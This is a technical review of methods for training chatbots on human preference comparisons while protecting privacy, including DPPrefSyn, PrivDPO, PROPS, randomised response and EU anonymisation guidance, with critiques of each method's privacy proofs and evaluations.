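The budgets are loose, though. If we ignore the small allowance δ, an adversary who starts with even odds about whether a particular instruction was in the data could, in the worst case, become about 95% certain that it was at ε = 2.91 and 99.7% certain at ε = 5.98. The budgets also apply to single instructions rather than to everything one person has asked.

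Somebody also has to give the generator the raw instructions, which some hospitals and companies won't allow. Aug-PE, an alternative, never shows the model private text. It repeatedly prompts an untuned model and keeps the outputs that most resemble the private data, but an untuned model often misses the style of a specialised field. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its generator writes a batch of synthetic documents, and the data owner scores each one for similarity to the private documents. The generator receives only noisy average scores and is trained by reinforcement learning to write documents that score higher.

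The method adds noise in proportion to the largest change that one private document can make to the similarity totals. It caps each similarity at a threshold c, so in a batch of s synthetic documents, one private document can add at most c to each of s totals, and the combined change has a length of at most c√s. GPT-4o also checks that the generator follows its public instructions, because otherwise the generator could learn to exploit quirks of the similarity measure. GPT-4o is an outside model, but it sees only synthetic documents and public prompts.

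Xu and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, news articles, meeting transcripts and real chat logs. It produced more realistic and more useful text than Aug-PE, and its text was as useful as that from generators that had access to the private text. They measured usefulness by how well small language models trained on the synthetic text predicted real text. Nobody has yet shown that chats made this way work as well for tuning a chatbot on preferences as Yu and colleagues' instructions do.

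### How EU law treats synthetic data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to describe their data and models as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators and issues guidance on the GDPR. Its Opinion 28/2024 concludes that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous (EDPB, 2024). Personal information can remain in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so they have to decide case by case.

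Under the test, the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or by accident. Both parts take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Differential privacy counts as evidence, but not as conclusive proof. So does resistance to membership inference and other known attacks, though the EDPB warns that passing an attack test shows resistance only to the attack tested. A regulator may also demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use.

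In July 2026 the board extended this reasoning to synthetic data in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public had until 30 October to comment, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft sets out three criteria: the data should contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody should be able to link it to other information about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

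The draft names AI models and synthetic data under the last criterion because people can query them for new information about a particular individual. An inference counts against the data only if it depends on that individual's record. One way to check is to produce the data with and without the record and see whether the inference works equally well both times. Differential privacy uses the same comparison and also permits guesses based on general patterns. Discovering that someone's record was in the original data could count against the data too. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset built from the members of a rowing club, where learning that someone is in the dataset reveals that they belong to the club.

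Calling data synthetic therefore gives no legal guarantee of privacy, and a mathematical guarantee requires someone to have bounded the influence of each record. If even one person is exposed, the whole dataset can fall under the GDPR unless the developer handles that person's part separately. The developer also has to keep checking whether people can be re-identified, which gets easier over time and, according to the draft, will probably become cheaper with AI agents.

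Turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing under the GDPR, so a company needs a legal basis for it even if the result is perfectly anonymous. For health data, it also needs one of the regulation's special exemptions. An outside provider that uses AI to label comparisons on a developer's behalf must treat the prompts as personal data whenever the developer has to, even if the provider couldn't identify anyone from them by itself.

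Parts of this may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the EU's data protection rules. The position is not yet law. According to White's news report, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. An article from the privacy campaign group noyb, *AI*, objects to Article 88bis, which by noyb's reading would generally let companies use personal data for AI without consent, on the assumption that they have a legitimate interest, and would leave people a right to object in specific cases. If the final law follows that text, anonymity will be no easier to achieve, but developers will have less reason to anonymise conversations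 because they will find it easier to justify training on real ones.

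## Can synthetic comparisons carry private preferences with a formal guarantee?

Yu and colleagues protected what people asked, but not the choices made by whoever compared the answers. DPPrefSyn aims to protect both within one privacy budget. Gao and Yang presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and to their knowledge no earlier system generates preference data with differential privacy.

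### From a private comparison to a public one

DPPrefSyn first turns each private comparison into a vector, d, that describes how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. A public embedding model converts the joined text of the prompt and chosen answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, and does the same for the prompt and rejected answer. Subtracting the second list from the first gives d.

The direction of d is informative if rewards are linear, which Gao and Yang assume. Each person has a list of weights θ, and an answer's reward is the inner product of θ with its embedding: multiply the numbers pair by pair and add up the results. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

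P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(θ · d)

The numbers in real embeddings have no readable meaning, but suppose an embedding had just two, one for warmth and one for how firmly the answer tells the reader what to do. In the HIV example, answer A might differ from answer B by d = (0.2, −0.6), making A slightly warmer and much less directive. For someone with weights θ = (1, −2), the gap in reward is 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of choosing A. People with similar weights should produce vectors that point in similar directions, so the system can group comparisons by taste without knowing who made them.

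Learning weights for 1,024 numbers would take more data than most clusters have. The system therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 20 directions along which the vectors vary most. The private version adds noise when it estimates those directions.

The next step is private clustering, for which Gao and Yang use five clusters. Ordinary k-means places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The private version in *Differentially Private k-Means Clustering* (2015) adds noise to each cluster's count and to the sums used for the average. It also fixes the number of rounds in advance, because every round uses some of the privacy budget.

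Each cluster gets its own reward model with 20 weights, θ. Training minimises the average of −log σ(θ · z), where z is the shortened version of d. Each comparison pulls θ towards its z and, as in DPO, the pull weakens as the model learns to predict that choice. The training algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), caps the size of each pull and adds noise, as Yu and colleagues did when they tuned their generator. The noise can easily be larger than one person's pull, but over thousands of steps it mostly cancels out, while the pulls from shared preferences add up.

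The system no longer needs the private texts after that. For each public prompt, the chat model LLaMA-7B-chat writes five answers. The system then draws one cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size, and uses that cluster's weights to pick a preferred and a rejected answer. It discards the pair if their scores differ by less than 0.5, the gap at which the weights would predict a 62% preference. Some of the public prompts come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written instructions that includes a request for a camping list. The man's click on a question about HIV could therefore help decide which camping list is labeled as preferred.

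### How the budget is spent

The PCA and the clustering each get an eighth of the privacy budget, and the reward models get the remaining three quarters. At ε = 2, that comes to 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. The five reward models can each use the full 1.5 because each comparison trains only one of them (parallel composition). Privacy loss is highest in the smallest cluster, where each comparison appears in a larger share of the batches, so the system drops any cluster with less than a ninth of the data, which may also remove minority preferences.

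Gao and Yang justify the rule by saying that modifying one data point affects only one cluster, which is true when a comparison is added or removed but not always when one is changed. If the man had clicked on B, his vector would have pointed the opposite way and might have landed in another cluster, which would change two reward models. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) notes that parallel composition doesn't generally hold when neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives at most 2ε for replacing it, as *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) shows. At a stated ε of 2, and ignoring δ, an adversary who starts at even odds about the man's click could then reach 98% certainty instead of 88%.

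The cluster sizes are a separate problem. Gao and Yang call the shares that guide the random draws a "DP histogram", but their algorithm computes them by dividing the number of comparisons in each cluster by the total, without adding noise. The proof in their Appendix A lists the PCA, the clustering and the training of the reward models as the components that use the private data, and omits the histogram.

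The clustering guarantee does not cover the histogram, because the clustering adds noise to protect the centres but not the assignments. Gao and Yang used IBM's diffprivlib library. In *Source code for diffprivlib.models.k_means* (2019), the last step assigns every vector to its nearest centre without noise, so anyone who counts the assignments gets exact cluster sizes. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a safer method, which releases noisy counts, uses a quarter of each round's privacy budget on them, and keeps the assignments internal.

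The leak is probably very small. In one of the private datasets, which has 14,167 comparisons, adding one to a cluster that holds a fifth of them would change the expected number of draws from that cluster by about 3 out of 52,000, while chance alone typically moves the number by about 90. The leak is worse when a cluster is close to the cut-off, because the system keeps a cluster of 1,575 comparisons and drops one of 1,574. Adding noise to the counts, as Yu and colleagues' filter does, would easily fix both problems. Without it, the proof doesn't quite establish the stated ε.

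### Better than the real thing

Gao and Yang tested the system on three public datasets, which they treated as private: questions and answers from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic-HH), and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. GPT-4o compared the tuned model's answers with those people had preferred in the test set.

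| Dataset | Training data | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Real, ε = 2 | 31.53% | 37.02% |
| Anthropic-HH | Real, no privacy | 31.98% | 38.72% |
| Anthropic-HH | Synthetic, ε = 2 | 55.21% | 56.48% |
| TL;DR | Real, ε = 2 | 22.57% | 62.02% |
| TL;DR | Real, no privacy | 23.82% | 64.52% |
| TL;DR | Synthetic, ε = 2 | 62.49% | 68.54% |
| OpenAssistant | Real, ε = 2 | 4.38% | 6.18% |
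| OpenAssistant | Real, no privacy | 4.75% | 8.20% |
| OpenAssistant | Synthetic, ε = 2 | 9.10% | 11.04% |

The synthetic data performed best on every dataset, even against real data with no privacy protection. The extra performance must have come from something other than information about the annotators' preferences. The synthetic pairs got all of that information from the original comparisons, through a noisy process that passed on very little, so they can't contain more of it than the originals did.

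Synthetic data's lead over private training on real data most likely comes from the model that wrote the answers. On Anthropic-HH, the lead was already 23.7 points after SFT, which never uses the rejected answers. DPO then added 1.3 points with synthetic pairs and 5.5 with real ones, so the lead shrank to 19.5. Gao and Yang also attribute the advantage after SFT mainly to a high-performance language model writing the candidates. The private weights determined which of five answers went into SFT, so they may have helped at that stage too.

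Changing the generator has dramatic effects. Gao and Yang repeated the OpenAssistant experiment at ε = 4 with three newer models and two different generators:

| Model being tuned | Untuned | Real data, private training | Synthetic, answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Synthetic, answers by Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17% | 54.92% | 51.69% | 86.52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30% | 30.06% | 36.01% | 36.24% |
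| Llama-3-8B | 16.15% | 45.79% | 42.28% | 60.25% |

When Llama generated the synthetic data, training on it produced worse results than private training on the real comparisons for two of the three models. Switching generators changed Qwen-3-4B's win rate by 35 points, while removing all the privacy noise changed it by less than one point.

### The authors' controls

Gao and Yang ran two controls to test whether DPPrefSyn's gain came from better public prompts or from its generator. Both used OpenAssistant at ε = 4, again with Pythia. In the main experiment, the baseline of private training on real data had scored 6.12% and DPPrefSyn 11.85%. When DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts instead of public ones, it still scored 10.39%. For the second control, they had LLaMA-7B-chat write answers for the baseline too, ranked them with a trained reward model, and applied private training to the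 resulting pairs, which raised the baseline to 9.52%.

Their conclusion that neither the prompts nor the generator fully explains the gain is fair, but the generator control alone closed about three fifths of the gap. The 9.52% and 10.39% results come from systems with the same prompts and generator. They differ by 0.87 points, and repeated DPPrefSyn runs at this setting in the main experiment had a standard deviation of one point.

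Even that small difference may have nothing to do with private preferences. The main baseline adds noise while training a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas DPPrefSyn adds it to a few short lists of weights and then trains the large model normally. The baseline also splits the private data in half, using one half for SFT and the other for DPO, to simplify the privacy accounting. These differences give synthesis practical advantages, but they would exist even if the weights reflected only a general preference for clear, complete answers.

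With only 5,000 public prompts, DPPrefSyn reached 9.44%, still ahead of the 8.20% from training on all the real data without privacy, so the number of public prompts doesn't fully explain the result either.

Gao and Yang report no baseline without the private signal, which would use the same prompts and the same five answers but pick the pair at random or let an AI judge pick it. Their results at ε = 0 can't serve as this baseline because they are for the untuned Pythia, which never trained on the generator's answers. Some of the private signal clearly does get through, because going from ε = 0.5 to no noise raised the final win rate from 55.1% to 57.5% on Anthropic-HH and from 67.5% to 72.2% on TL;DR. Using one cluster instead of several also lowered performance. But a developer deciding whether to collect sensitive comparisons needs to know how much they add over an AI judge, and these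 results can't show that.

### Two systems that learn from private text

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPri, which uses comparisons to produce synthetic text under a privacy guarantee. The private text stays on its owners' devices. A server has a language model write ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts and sends the samples' embeddings to the devices. Each device scores every sample by its average similarity to the owner's texts, limits the overall size of its list of scores, and adds noise. The server sees only the combined scores. For each prompt, the best-scoring sample becomes the preferred answer and the fifth-best becomes the rejected one. The server then tunes the language model on these pairs with DPO.

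Using the fifth-best sample as the rejected answer worked better than using the worst. A very poor sample is so easy to distinguish from the best one that the model learns little from the pair, while noise could easily swap the best and second-best. DPPrefSyn always rejects the lowest-scoring of its five answers, so some of its pairs may be uninformative for the same reason.

POPri's guarantee covers everything one device contributes, whereas DPPrefSyn's covers one comparison. But POPri's comparisons record only which sample looks more like the private text, not anyone's opinion of an answer. Hou and colleagues trained a small model on the synthetic text and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word of real text. On biology abstracts, accuracy rose from 60.6% for the untuned model to 68.6% at both ε = 1 and ε = 7. Training on the real abstracts without privacy protection gave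 72.2%.

DP-RFT, which trains its generator by reinforcement learning on noisy similarity scores, gives similarly flat results. Xu and colleagues also tested text from the same generator before it received any private signal. On real chat logs, GPT-2's accuracy was 33.0% with text from the untrained generator, 45.0% after DP-RFT at ε = 1, and 45.3% after DP-RFT without noise. On BBC news articles, the corresponding figures were 33.5%, 33.9% and 33.6%. Noise made almost no difference on either dataset, but the private signal added 12 points on the chat logs and almost nothing on the news. DPPrefSyn's fairly flat results could therefore come from a private signal that helps substantially or from one that barely helps.

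Xu and colleagues also directly measured how similar the synthetic text was to the private text, and found that greater similarity does not guarantee better model accuracy. When they removed the check that the generator was following its public instructions, average similarity on medical abstracts rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but GPT-2's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 36.9%.

### What the attack test can detect

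Gao and Yang also attacked their tuned models with PREMIA, the membership inference attack on preference data. The attack had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70, depending on the model, after private training on real data at ε = 4, and 0.50 to 0.51 after training on synthetic pairs.

The scores stayed at that level when Gao and Yang removed all the noise, so differential privacy can't be the reason. PREMIA tests whether the recorded answers have become more probable, and a model trained on synthetic pairs was not trained on those answers. The private data affects the model only through a set of PCA directions, five lists of 20 weights and the cluster shares, which hold too little information to store anybody's message. The design itself is therefore good protection against verbatim leaks.

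But the result provides very little evidence about whether the stated ε is right. Checking that would require canaries designed for DPPrefSyn, just as Meeus and colleagues needed canaries designed for synthetic text. An auditor could plant comparisons with unusual difference vectors, or in a cluster close to the cut-off, and see whether the rankings of public answers changed.

### Do the synthetic pairs match the annotators?

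A win rate judged by GPT-4o measures how often GPT-4o picks the tuned model's answer. The 56.48% win rate on Anthropic-HH means that it usually picked that answer over the one people had preferred. That may well reflect better writing. Suppose the private annotators mostly wanted to leave the decision about HIV disclosure with the man. A model could urge him to disclose, against their judgement, and still win because its prose was clearer and kinder. In a head-to-head test on OpenAssistant, DPPrefSyn's answers beat those from private training about 70% to 74% of the time, but GPT-4o was also the judge in that test.

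The nearest thing to a direct test is in Gao and Yang's appendix. On held-out Anthropic-HH comparisons, the linear reward model gave the human-preferred answer the higher score 66% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-2 fully tuned as a reward model on the same data. So 20 weights per cluster can predict human choices better than guessing, which would be right half the time, but the model still gets a third of them wrong. Gao and Yang don't give the privacy budget for this test or explain which cluster's weights they applied to each comparison. The test also covers only the reward model, not the synthetic pairs or the tuned language model.

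They also tested whether the clusters correspond to groups of people. The datasets don't record which group each annotator belonged to, so they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups. For each Alpaca prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer for a primary school pupil and one that only a PhD student in the field could follow, and each simulated group preferred the answer written for it. Clustering without noise produced one cluster with 95.6% PhD preferences and another with 93.1% pupil preferences. But these groups were very easy to separate. They made opposite choices between the same two answers, so their difference vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions, and every pair had the same obvious contrast in style. People who disagree about disclosing HIV probably won't differ as consistently on their other questions.

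The examples Gao and Yang print don't settle the question. Most of the preferred answers are fuller, and a few of the rejected ones stop before giving any answer. But one preferred answer explains why 4/16 equals 1/4 by stating that 4 equals 1/4 and 16 equals 4. For a request about laundering money, both answers refuse and suggest legal alternatives, so it is hard to see what value the pair could teach.

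A better test would use real comparisons that the system had not been trained on. A model tuned by DPO has an implied reward for every answer, so researchers could count how often it gives the human choice the higher reward. They could repeat the count for a model trained on the real comparisons and one trained on randomly picked pairs, then break the results down by topic. The results on contested questions would show whether the synthetic comparisons had preserved the private annotators' judgements.

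### Do preferences stay the same from one question to the next?

The private and public prompts can cover entirely different subjects. Gao and Yang argue that this doesn't matter, because a person's underlying preference stays the same across the many subjects they may ask an AI model about. If so, the system only has to reproduce the mix of weights θ, and any reasonable set of prompts will do.

This is plausible for style, since someone who likes short answers about cooking may well like short answers about tax. It is much less plausible for values. The man with HIV might want a chatbot to leave the decision about disclosure to him, but to tell him firmly to go to hospital if he has chest pain. In the two-number example, his weight on directiveness would be negative for the first question and positive for the second.

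Research on personalisation mostly treats preferences as partly stable. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives each user two vectors, one for lasting tastes and one for the current session, but tested this only on simulated users. *P-GenRM* (2026) infers a new persona for each situation. To show why, it gives the example of a user, not specially selected, whose preferences vary between scenarios. People aren't perfectly consistent even on a single question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) notes that the amount people say they would pay for something depends on how the question is framed.

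DPPrefSyn clusters comparisons individually without tracking who made them, so the man's choices about HIV and chest pain could fall into different clusters. It then draws a cluster at random for each public prompt, regardless of the prompt's content, so weights learned mainly from medical questions may rank camping lists. Clustering this way would be sensible for preferences that vary by subject if the system recorded which subjects belonged to each cluster.

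In real data, a cluster may also represent the subjects people ask about as much as their tastes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found that one kept mostly to four topics, largely history and government, while another ranged over more than 20. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes some of the prompt's influence but probably not all of it, since each embedding covers the prompt and the answer together.

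Gao and Yang's main evidence is that win rates held up when the prompts changed. DPPrefSyn did slightly better with Alpaca prompts than with OpenAssistant ones. This shows that answer quality holds up when the subject changes, but leaves open whether judgements about values do too.

Generating the public prompts with Yu and colleagues' method would be an improvement, because they would then cover the same subjects as the private ones, including questions about disclosing HIV. The system could then apply each cluster's weights to the subjects it came from. The two privacy budgets, 2.91 for the prompts and 2 for the preferences, would add up to 4.91. That is a loose guarantee, but the synthetic comparisons would at least be about the questions on which the annotators' judgement mattered.

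The generator would still limit what the annotators could express. Hou and colleagues illustrate this problem in their own system with a public model that writes only in English and a user whose texts are all in Spanish. The user still has to score the samples, and may reinforce a model that is no use to them. DPPrefSyn's reward models also can only choose among the answers they are given. If all five answers tell the man that he must disclose, the weights can favour the gentlest, but private feedback can't produce one that leaves the decision with him. Training directly on the real comparisons avoids this limit because answer A is already in the data.

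## Can the human comparisons be kept and protected with noise instead?

A developer can train on people's own comparisons and hide each choice with random noise. The simplest way is randomised response, a technique from 1965 for survey questions that people tend to answer evasively. In the HIV example, the man clicks on answer A, but with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) his phone sends the developer B instead. That happens 26.9% of the time at ε = 1 and 47.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, where the report is barely more informative than a coin toss.

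His phone is e^ε times as likely to report A when he chose A as when he chose B, so the method gives preference privacy with δ = 0. The flip happens on his phone, so a thief who copied the developer's files would find his question but not his true choice.

### Why flipped labels bias DPO

Suppose 90% of people prefer A. After the flips at ε = 1, only 68% of the labels favor A. Ordinary DPO doesn't correct for the flips, so it learns a reward gap of 0.78 when the true gap is 2.20. More data doesn't help, because the share would still be 68% with a million labels.

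The effect on individual updates is easy to work out. Each DPO update has a weight, ψ, that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. A true label pushes the model towards A with strength ψ, and a flipped one pushes it towards B with strength 1 − ψ. If labels flip at rate q, the average push towards A is

(1 − q)ψ − q(1 − ψ) = ψ − q

At ε = 1, the push starts at 0.23 instead of 0.5 and reaches zero when ψ has fallen to 0.269. The model's predicted probability that A wins is then 73%, and on average DPO stops increasing it there, even if everyone prefers A. At ε = 0.1, it stops at 52.5%. Jiang and colleagues show that using more comparisons in each update reduces ordinary random error but not this bias.

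The more popular answer stays ahead because every opinion is equally likely to flip. But the flips weaken the preference that DPO learns from. A 60% majority becomes 55% at ε = 1, and a nearly unanimous view looks like a mild one.

### Adding noise to every parameter

DP-SGD, which Yu and colleagues used to tune their generator, leaves the labels alone and puts the noise into the updates. Each comparison's pull on the model is a gradient g, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to reduce the loss. The cap C works by shortening any gradient that is longer:

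clip(g, C) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

The noise is proportional to C and is added to every number in the batch's total, which protects the prompt and the answers as well as the label.

A language model has so many parameters that the noise can be much larger than the contribution from the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to Qwen2.5-3B, capping each comparison's contribution at 1 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 per parameter. Across the model's roughly three billion parameters, that noise has a combined length of about 20,000, while the 64 comparisons in a batch can contribute at most 64. Most of the noise is in directions unrelated to preferences, but it still changes the model.

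Reward accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the tuned model's implied reward is higher for the answer that people preferred, so guessing gives 50%. On Anthropic-HH, DP-SGD reached 55% at ε = 16, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO. Changing the cap didn't help. An ε of 16 lets an adversary's odds grow by a factor of nearly nine million, so DP-SGD guaranteed almost no worst-case protection despite the lost accuracy. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD processes each comparison's gradient separately.

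Cho and Sun also point out that the cap distorts learning. A DPO gradient can grow without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, so the cap shrinks the gradients from some comparisons far more than those from others.

Jiang and colleagues' test put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, though, because they kept the batch size at 64, and larger batches would have diluted the noise. When Gao and Yang trained a different model privately on Anthropic-HH, at a much stricter ε of 2, its win rate fell by less than two points. DP-SGD may work with better settings, but it adds more noise than is needed to hide a single choice between two responses.

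### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO to hide only the click, which affects the update along a single direction. Along that direction, the update has strength ψ if the man chose A and ψ − 1 if he chose B, where a negative number means a push towards B. PrivDPO only has to make those two numbers hard to tell apart. If he chose A, it replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
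- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

If he chose B, it uses the same two numbers with the probabilities swapped. At the start of training with ε = 1, his choice of A produces a push of 1.08 towards A 73% of the time and an equal push towards B 27% of the time. The average push is 0.5 towards A, the same as in an ordinary update, so the bias disappears and the random errors tend to cancel across a batch.

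The training code multiplies each comparison's loss by a random number, in this example 2.16 or −2.16. It doesn't compute the separate gradients that make DP-SGD slow, and training takes hardly any longer than ordinary DPO.

Reward accuracy on Anthropic-HH at ε = 1 was close to that of ordinary DPO:

| Model | Randomised response | PrivDPO | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
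| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

For Qwen, PrivDPO kept 13.6 of the 14.8 points that ordinary DPO gained over guessing. Most of these results come from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the 1.2-point gap between the two methods is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers was 0.109 with randomised response, 0.316 with PrivDPO and 0.393 without privacy. These gaps fit the argument that flipped labels weaken preferences more than they reverse them.

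The loss in quality was clearer at ε = 0.5. GPT-4.1 judged PrivDPO's answers better than those of ordinary DPO 48.7% of the time for Qwen, but only 40.2% for Pythia. Larger models still performed well under the stricter privacy budget. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both reached about 65% reward accuracy.

Reward accuracy is a more direct test of whether a model has learned people's choices than any measure Gao and Yang report for models trained on DPPrefSyn's synthetic pairs, but it is still an average over all subjects.

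### The same result from flipped labels

PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response comes from removing the bias, and flipped labels can give the same result. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* contains a loss designed to cancel the effect of the flips on a reward model. Applied to DPO, it becomes

(1 − q) × (DPO loss for the reported label) − q × (DPO loss for the opposite label)

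Differentiating this gives PrivDPO's two possible updates, each scaled by 1 − 2q and occurring with the same probability as in PrivDPO. At ε = 1 the scaling factor is 0.46, which a higher learning rate can offset. The table above therefore compares essentially the same noise with and without the correction.

PrivDPO, as Jiang and colleagues present it, assumes that the developer holds everyone's true labels. With the corrected loss, the man's phone can instead flip his label before sending it. The developer can then train on the flipped labels as many times as it likes, because they are already private. PrivDPO makes a new random draw each time it uses a comparison, so every extra pass uses more of the privacy budget.

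### What PrivDPO leaves unprotected

PrivDPO gives only preference privacy, which assumes that prompts and answers are public. Its guarantee also covers only the DPO stage. If a model learned someone's choice before then, adding noise during DPO doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues started from models that other organisations had already tuned, in some cases on undisclosed data, and they can't rule out that this data overlapped with their test datasets.

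The usual SFT on preferred answers would also break the guarantee, so Jiang and colleagues instead train equally on both answers in each pair, without using the preference labels. The drawback is that this also trains the model to write answers that people rejected, and in a harmlessness dataset some of those are harmful.

### PROPS

Teku and colleagues combine protection with substitution. Their system, PROPS, flips every label by randomised response and then works in two stages:

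1. It trains a model with DPO on half of the comparisons.
2. That model labels the other half, PROPS combines its labels with the flipped human ones, and DPO continues on the result.

To combine the labels sensibly, PROPS needs to know how often the model is wrong, but the true labels are hidden. It can still count how often the model disagrees with the flipped labels. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if the model errs at rate m, independently of the flips, the disagreement rate is

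μ = m(1 − q) + q(1 − m), which gives m = (μ − q)/(1 − 2q)

At ε = 1, a disagreement rate of 44% implies that the model is wrong 37% of the time.

The estimate becomes unreliable when privacy is strict. At ε = 0.1 the denominator is only 0.05, which multiplies any error in μ by 20. With 500 comparisons, chance typically moves μ by about two percentage points and the estimate by about 45. Teku and colleagues checked their estimates against the true labels at five privacy budgets between 0.1 and 5. The estimate was closest at ε = 0.1, where it was 42.1% and the true rate was 41.3%, but this was probably partly luck.

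PROPS weights each label by log((1 − error rate)/error rate) and picks the answer with more weight. Because each comparison has only two labels, this amounts to using the more reliable source throughout, as a proof in Teku and colleagues' appendix shows. PROPS therefore switches from noisy human feedback to AI feedback when the privacy budget, ε, is small enough. In the paper's check, the model looked more reliable than the flipped labels only at ε = 0.1, where 47.5% of the labels are flipped. At ε = 0.5, 37.8% are flipped and the model's estimated error rate was 46.8%, so PROPS would have used the human labels.

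This makes the results hard to interpret. GPT-4 compared PROPS with plain randomised response on 100 test prompts per dataset. At ε = 0.1, PROPS won or tied 62% to 72% of the time on a dataset about truthfulness and 47% to 55% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Two identical systems would score above 50%, because ties count as successes. The highest score, 86%, came at ε = 0.5 on AlpacaEval. If error rates there resembled those in the check, the model's labels did not affect that result, and the gain came from something else in the two-stage training. PROPS also did better than DP-SGD at ε = 0.1, by margins ranging from small to large, but it made more passes through the data.

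The test models were GPT-2 with 355 million and 774 million parameters and Pythia with one billion, each trained on at most about 2,000 comparisons. Adding a third stage made the results worse at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that PROPS uses part of the dataset for ordinary SFT, which leaves the choices in that part unprotected.

Replacing flipped labels with a model's labels may also change whose opinions remain in the training data. Random flips affect everyone equally, but a model is more likely to be wrong about people with unusual views. If most people in the first half urged disclosure, the model would probably label the man's comparison that way too, and his choice of A would be lost.

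### When one person gives many labels

Randomised response hides a single choice well but does little to hide a pattern across many choices. Suppose a rater compares 50 pairs of political answers and always picks the more left-wing one. At ε = 1, about 37 of the 50 reported labels will favour the left-wing answer, compared with about 13 for a rater who always picks the more right-wing one. Anyone who obtained the labels grouped by rater could easily tell the two raters apart, although they could not be certain of either rater's true choice on any particular question.

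Teku and colleagues state the general rule that if each label has a budget of ε, a person who gives k labels has a guarantee of only kε. For the 50 political comparisons, the total is ε = 50, which is no guarantee in practice.

A more careful calculation sometimes helps. It accepts a small allowance δ′ and gives a total budget of

kε² + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

With δ′ = 0.00001, the formula gives a total ε of 5.8 for 100 labels at ε = 0.1 each, compared with 10 from simple addition. At ε = 1 each, it gives 148, which is worse than the simple total of 100, so the formula is useful only when each label already has a strict budget. To keep the total for all 100 labels at ε = 1, the developer would have to set ε to about 0.02 for each label, which would flip 49.5% of them.

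A doctor hired to rate medical answers could easily supply hundreds of labels. The developer could accept only a few from each doctor, but it would then need to hire more doctors. It could also set a privacy budget for all of one user's labels from the outset, as *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* does, and design the noise around that total.

### Protecting only the reward model

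The man's question about HIV needs full-record privacy. Cho and Sun provide it by using DP-SGD to train far fewer weights than a language model has. They freeze the chat model Gemma-2B-IT, which converts each prompt and answer into a fixed list of numbers, and train only the weights that turn those numbers into a reward. The gradient for one comparison is the difference between the two answers' lists, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If no list is longer than L, no gradient can be longer than 2L, so the developer can set the cap at 2L without distorting the learning.

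Cho and Sun leave the language model unchanged. They have it write N answers to each new question and use the private reward model to pick the best. This doesn't access the private records again, so by the post-processing property it uses no more of the privacy budget. DPPrefSyn also adds its noise to small reward models, but uses them to label training data.

Picking from a list of candidate answers can give a bad result when the list is short. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and the human label favours a refusal. The system picked an answer containing an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more. The language model therefore has to write several answers to every question.

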